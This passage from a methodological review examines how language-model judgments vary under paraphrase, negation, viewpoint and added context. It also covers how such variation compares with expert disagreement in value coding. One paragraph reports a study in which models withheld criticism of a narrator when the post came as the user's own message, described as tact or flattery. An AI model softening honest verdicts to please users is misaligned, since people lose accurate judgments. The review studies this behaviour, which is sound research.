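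Newer models seem fairly steady when only the wording changes. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports that paraphrasing part of a clinical dilemma changed fewer than 9% of decisions by three frontier models, which was not clearly different from the 3% that changed when the prompt stayed the same. Reversing the ethical content changed many more decisions. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on both wordings in at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise rate, but both results suggest that the high rates of changed verdicts reported elsewhere come mostly from older or smaller models and from changes that go beyond paraphrase.

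Negation is a borderline case of rewording. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed with statements of the form "They should do this" and "They should not do this" about 14 dilemmas. They counted disagreement with the second statement as support for the action. By that count, four small open models supported the action 24% of the time under the first wording and 77% under the second.

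The models rejected about three-quarters of the statements under both wordings, so their raw answers barely changed even though their support for the action appeared to reverse. They rejected 76% of the "should" statements, which counts as 24% support for the action, and 77% of the "should not" statements, which counts as 77% support. Some models in the insurance study showed a similar pattern by always answering yes. A person could also reject both statements without contradiction, by thinking the action permissible but not required, but Elkins and Chun found only one explicit answer of this kind among 198 responses labelled by people. By the same labels, the agree/disagree count overstated real support by 38%. Larger commercial models were mostly steadier, although agreement between models fell from 73% under "should" to 59% under "should not".

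Changes of viewpoint are harder to classify, because a third-person retelling can keep every fact and still change whom the model is addressing. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 200 Reddit posts twice, once asking for comments on "the narrator" and once sending the post as the user's own message. Depending on the model, between 27.7% and 46.3% of the verdicts critical of the narrator disappeared in the second version, and changes in the other direction were much rarer. The second version did not ask for an evaluation, so the models may have been answering a different request. This variation reflects tact or flattery, and there is no particular reason for it to be greatest on the dilemmas that divide people.

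The persuasion edits change the question. If a narrator adds that they have reacted this way before, the reader learns something about them and may reasonably blame them more. Even a change in tone can count as evidence. In one dilemma, a man had questioned his girlfriend's choice to drink caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed no one, but when his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him.

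*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a survey of 132 people whose verdicts on 20 scenarios also shifted significantly under all three kinds of added context. Models that agreed with people on the original scenarios did not necessarily shift as people did, and one small model that agreed with people on only 35% of the original scenarios shifted much as they did. A study that pooled changes like these with paraphrases would count sensible responses to new facts as instability.

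## What a match or a mismatch shows

Kostina and colleagues suggest that a model whose answers vary on the values that divide experts may be sensitive to ambiguity in the material, and they attribute a mismatch to something in the model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean similarly name unclear texts and coding rules as the common source when texts divide both coders and models. Both inferences are reasonable first guesses, but a model can match the experts' pattern without detecting any ambiguity, and a mismatch can come from the choice of experts as easily as from the model.

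### How a noisy coder matches the pattern

Suppose two people sort planks by eye into those longer than a metre and those shorter. They agree about a plank of 50 centimetres but often disagree about one of 99. Software that estimates length from photographs will also change its answer on the 99-centimetre plank when the camera moves slightly. The software's answers vary on the same planks that the people disagree about, even though every plank has exactly one length.

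A threshold model describes the same situation in value coding. Each passage has a strength s, which is how far its evidence for security lies above the point where a coder should answer yes (or below it, if s is negative). Changes of wording add random noise to s with a standard deviation of σ, and differences between experts add noise with a standard deviation of τ. The answer is yes whenever the total is above zero, so

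share of prompts that produce a yes = Φ(s/σ)

share of experts who answer yes = Φ(s/τ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from the middle. The table uses σ = 0.5 and τ = 1.

| Strength s | Prompts: yes | Prompts: SD | Experts: yes | Experts: SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.37 | 69% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 98% | 0.15 | 84% | 0.37 |
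| 2 | almost 100% | 0.01 | 98% | 0.15 |

The model varies less than the experts on every passage except the one at zero, but the passages fall in the same order when ranked by either set of standard deviations, so rho is 1. The order is the same for any σ and τ, because each standard deviation depends only on how far the passage is from the threshold.

The threshold model gives each passage a single number, so it cannot represent a passage that supports two readings. Any coder that judges strength roughly correctly and is slightly inconsistent will match the experts' pattern. A high rho is therefore good evidence that a model judges strength well, but not that it can detect rival readings.

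An unclear codebook can also produce a match. If it has no rule on parents' hopes for their children, experts may disagree on every passage about such hopes, and a model's answers may vary across prompts, even when the parents speak plainly. Nakamura, Tan and Yean raised agreement among people and most recent models by rewriting one codebook, so the old rules had probably caused part of the shared variation. A team that blamed the texts would keep sending such passages to a second coder when one extra rule could settle them all.

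Other items are hard without being ambiguous. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made small changes to questions about pictures and treated unstable answers as a sign of ambiguity. With Gemma 3 27B, their method wrongly flagged 46 clear questions as ambiguous, 22 of which asked the model to count something. People miscount too, so human and model answers could easily both vary on the same counting questions.

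A model may also have learned from its training text how often people draw each conclusion from a passage like the one about the mother who saves, and reproduce those proportions. This comes closest to what a research team hopes for, since the variation in the model's answers would reflect how people disagree. The model might still fail to match the human proportions on material unlike its training text, such as translated interviews about household money in China.

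### Why a capable model can fail to match

A constant bias is enough to spoil the match. Suppose a model overestimates the strength of security in every passage by one unit, with σ and τ as before. For a passage at s = 0, which divides the experts evenly, the model answers yes under 98% of prompts. Its answers split evenly on a passage at s = −1, which 84% of experts reject. Across five passages at s = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, rho falls from 1 to 0.41, although the model still ranks the passages perfectly by strength.

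The models' extra security labels in the interview study may have lowered their pattern correlations in this way, though a bias towards one value would disturb only part of a ranking of ten. Researchers could check this by collecting graded ratings and moving the model's cut-off until it marks security as often as the experts do. If rho then rises, the model was varying on the wrong passages only because its cut-off was misplaced.

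A model's answers also can't vary between two readings if it has learned only one. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) distinguishes the valid answers to a question from those a particular model can reach. For example, the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has two valid answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one, but some models may have learned about only one film. In the paper's tests, larger models tended to reach more of the valid answers, but even the strongest fell well short of reaching all of them. Similarly, an expert who knows a region well might label a remark about supporting one's parents as tradition, while a model without that knowledge labels it as benevolence under every prompt.

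Models that have learned both readings of a question may still answer using only one. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models' uncertainty scores were lower for ambiguous questions than for questions they answered incorrectly, and attributes this to models tending to pick one reading arbitrarily. Using Gemma 3 27B, Chen and colleagues failed to detect 164 ambiguous questions, of which 154 were unclear about which thing they referred to. For 69 of those 154, the model gave at most two different answers across all the altered versions.

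Later training can narrow the answers further, as it did when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues rewarded a small Gemma model for well-argued answers. Training on problems with checkable answers teaches a model to find the one right answer, which may work poorly on texts that have two. This could explain why models trained this way usually did worse than chat models on the close splits that Ni and colleagues tested.

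Some mismatches come from the panel. The six experts in the interview study were anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, and they may have learned in their professions to notice different things in the same remark about savings. One model under eight configurations has no obvious equivalent of these professional differences. If they cause the mismatch, experts should disagree more across professions than within them, although six people are too few for a firm answer. Prompting the model to take on each profession in turn would show whether it can reproduce the differences.

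The measured spread probably also includes sampling noise, because Kostina and colleagues ran the models at their recommended temperatures. They also had to change the random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) when the output broke down, mostly with DeepSeek and Mistral. Variation from either source has little to do with what the interviewees meant.

### Paraphrases and clarifications

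A model that gives several answers to a factual question may not know the answer, or the question may be ambiguous. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes separating these causes by adding clarifications to the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might be that the country is the United States. If the answers agree under each clarification but differ between clarifications, the question was ambiguous. If they still vary under a single clarification, the model is unsure of the answer.

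To measure this, Hou and colleagues split the entropy of the pooled answers as Scherrer and colleagues did, but varied clarifications instead of question forms. The divergence between clarifications measures ambiguity in the input, and the average entropy within a clarification measures the remaining uncertainty. Scherrer and colleagues treated divergence between question forms as a sign of inconsistency in the model, so what the divergence means depends on what changed between prompts.

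The table applies this split to the saving mother. Overall, two invented models each pick security half the time and benevolence the other half. The clarifications are that her family recently lost its savings, which favours security, and that the family is comfortably off, which favours benevolence.

| | Picks security if the savings are gone | Picks security if the family is well off | Pooled entropy | Between clarifications | Within clarifications |
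|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that settles | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Model that stays unsure | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Without the clarifications, both models could give the same mixture of answers under any set of paraphrases, so only they can show that one model was choosing between two readings of the prompt.

Hou and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. They used rephrasings to find questions the model answered incorrectly, and clarifications to find ambiguous ones. They measured detection of ambiguity with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen ambiguous question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clear one, where 0.5 is guessing. On factual questions, the AUROC was 0.717 with clarifications written by GPT-4 and 0.549 with the entropy of repeated answers to the unaltered question. It was 0.898 with the dataset's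 own clarifications, so finding the right clarifications was a large part of the difficulty.

On this view, variation across paraphrases mainly reflects the model's own uncertainty, because a paraphrase adds nothing that could settle an ambiguity. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) instead call variation across five paraphrases "input ambiguity" and measure gaps in knowledge by comparing separately fine-tuned copies of a model. Their label is hard to accept for one of their own examples, where paraphrases of a question about which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993 led to conflicting answers. The question has only one sensible reading, so the model more likely had not learned the date. Other trivia questions are ambiguous, as Taparia and colleagues point out (an actor's "first movie" could be the first credited role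 or the first appearance), so their measure probably captures both ambiguity and gaps in knowledge.

*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) takes a lack of variation as a hint that a sentence is inherently ambiguous, if models give the same wrong answer to most of its paraphrases. This is plausible because many such sentences contained hedges like "may influence". But the same pattern would appear if the models shared a mistaken belief or the answer key was wrong.

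A better formula for the model's answers can't settle these disputes. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that no function of a model's answer probabilities can separate its own errors from real ambiguity. Suppose a model gives security and benevolence a probability of one half each. Those probabilities are exactly right if experts split evenly, but badly wrong if all the experts choose security. More paraphrases don't help, since the model would give the same answers to them whatever the experts thought. Expert labels supply outside evidence, which is a good reason to compare the model's spread with the experts'. But experts may split as evenly over a borderline passage as over an ambiguous one, so their labels alone don't separate those cases.

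Paraphrasing can also remove an ambiguity before anyone measures it. A model that rewrites "When did the team win the championship?" may assume a particular team and name it in the new version. When Chen and colleagues replaced mechanical edits, such as dictionary synonyms, with a model's paraphrases, AUROC on one set of picture questions fell from 0.708 to 0.637. In value coding, the transcript normally stays the same and only the instructions are reworded, so the risk is limited to ambiguities in the rules. The risk is greater in studies that have a model retell a moral dilemma, because the retelling can settle what the narrator left open.

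### Tests that separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when researchers change more than the wording.

| Cause of the variation | Supply missing context | Add a missing rule | Ask the model for a rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passage has two readings | Experts and model settle on an answer that depends on the context | Little change | It gives one that experts accept |
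| The codebook is unclear | Little change | Experts and model settle on the passages the rule covers | It describes a gap in the rules |
| The strength is near the threshold | Little change | Different passages become borderline | It can report only a close call |
| The model has learned the value poorly | Little change | The model settles, but experts were never divided | It gives one that experts reject |

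These are tendencies, since context can also add evidence that moves a borderline passage away from the threshold. Interviews suit the context test well because researchers can show experts and the model a short passage alone, then with the surrounding pages, and see whether both settle on the same answer.

Clarifications that researchers write themselves need more care. Tang and colleagues require a clarification to leave exactly one answer, which must also be a valid answer to the original question. They ask a model for all plausible answers, have it write a clarification for each, and keep an answer only if the model reliably gives it again when answering the clarified question. In value coding, a line such as "her only aim is to help her daughter" would push almost any coder towards benevolence. A sensible control is to write equally strong clarifications for a value that no expert chose.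 If the model adopts that value just as readily, its change of answer shows only that it follows the prompt.

The codebook test also needs a control. A new rule about parents' hopes should reduce the spread on passages about them and leave it unchanged on other passages. If the spread falls on all passages, the longer instructions may have made everyone more careful, or more likely to answer no.

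Rewording the instructions for people would directly test the threshold model, which predicts that people will change their answers most on passages near the threshold, where the language model's answers also change. If experts disagree about a passage but none of them change their answers when the instructions are reworded, their disagreement probably comes from stable differences in training or outlook. The rewording experiment by Li and colleagues did not test this prediction because it pooled its texts.

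Asking a model for the rival reading can reveal an ambiguity that does not show in its ordinary answers. Tang and colleagues cite work by Su and Cardie in which models often recognised that a question was ambiguous when asked, but otherwise answered as though it were clear. Smaller models may not recognise ambiguity even when asked. When Chen and colleagues asked models of 3 to 27 billion parameters whether a question was ambiguous, most results were close to chance.

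Researchers should therefore ask the model to quote the lines that support each reading. A model that has only a strength for each passage could label security a close call, but it could not quote one line that supports security and another that supports benevolence. Experts who don't know where the readings came from can then judge whether both are defensible. Researchers should do the same for clear passages, because a fluent model can produce a second reading of almost anything.

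The model's prediction of how the experts will split is easier to score, and Ni and colleagues found that it can also estimate disagreement better than repeated answers do. But a correct prediction could come from judging strength, recognising two readings or having seen similar labels in training, so predictions are more useful for finding disputed passages than for explaining why they are disputed.

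### Sending passages to human review

A team can decide which passages need a second coder without knowing why the model's answers vary, since borderline and ambiguous passages equally deserve another look. The cause matters once the second coder disagrees. The team then needs a better codebook if the rule is unclear, a record of both readings if both are defensible, or a different model if the current one is weak.

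Nakamura, Tan and Yean recommend first having people code a small random sample by hand and using the hard cases to improve the codebook. Several models then label more texts, and people review those the models disagree on. The team keeps revising the codebook until new rules no longer resolve the disagreements. It should drop any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, because that model's variation probably comes from its own weakness.

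Random checks are still necessary after this stage, because trying more prompts will never flag a passage that all the models consistently read the same way.

### Ambiguity-aware bounds

Some texts stay ambiguous even under the best codebook, and forcing a label on them makes the final statistics look more certain than they are. Nakamura, Tan and Yean propose reporting a range instead. Suppose 800 of a team's 1,000 texts are clear, and 300 of those express security. The share expressing security is 30% (300 ÷ 1,000) if none of the 200 ambiguous texts count, and 50% (500 ÷ 1,000) if all of them do. Any defensible reading of the ambiguous texts gives a share within that range, provided the labels on the clear texts are right.

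The width of the range equals the share of ambiguous texts, so missing some of them makes the range too narrow, while wrongly calling a clear text ambiguous only makes it wider. The researchers therefore advise treating a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible.

Nobody has to read all 1,000 texts to estimate the range. Models flag the texts on which they disagree, people check a random sample, and the errors in the sample correct the total:

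ambiguous texts ≈ texts flagged + (ambiguous texts missed in the sample − clear texts flagged in the sample) ÷ share of texts sampled

Suppose models flag 150 of 1,000 texts as ambiguous, and people check a random 100 of the 1,000. In that sample, people find eight ambiguous texts that the models missed and three clear texts that the models flagged. The estimated number of ambiguous texts is 150 + (8 − 3) ÷ 0.1, or 200.

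This correction works on average even if the flags are poor, so a partial match can be useful. How much it helps depends on the quality of the flags. In the example, the 95% margin of error is about 60 texts either way, compared with about 75 if the team ignores the models and scales up the number of ambiguous texts in its sample. Weaker flags can widen the margin. By the earlier estimate, repeated runs of GPT-OSS would miss more than half of the texts the coders disagreed on in the 14 political science tasks. Using those flags in this formula would make the margin about 8% wider than using none.

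Nakamura, Tan and Yean applied the bounds to a study of which countries present climate change to the United Nations as a security threat. They reviewed 200 speech segments and judged 24 to be ambiguous. One borderline text called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but did not mention a role for the Security Council, and the study's definition required one. Seven models labelled all 4,525 segments in the analysis. When the researchers allowed for every defensible reading, the estimated effect of a country's status could change direction.

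The reversal comes from a severe test. To find the lowest possible effect for permanent members of the Security Council, the calculation generally codes ambiguous segments as "no" when a permanent member is speaking and as "yes" when another country is. No sensible codebook would treat speakers so differently, so the original conclusion could still be correct. A fairer check would be to write out each plausible rule for coding ambiguous segments, apply it to every country alike and repeat the analysis under each rule.
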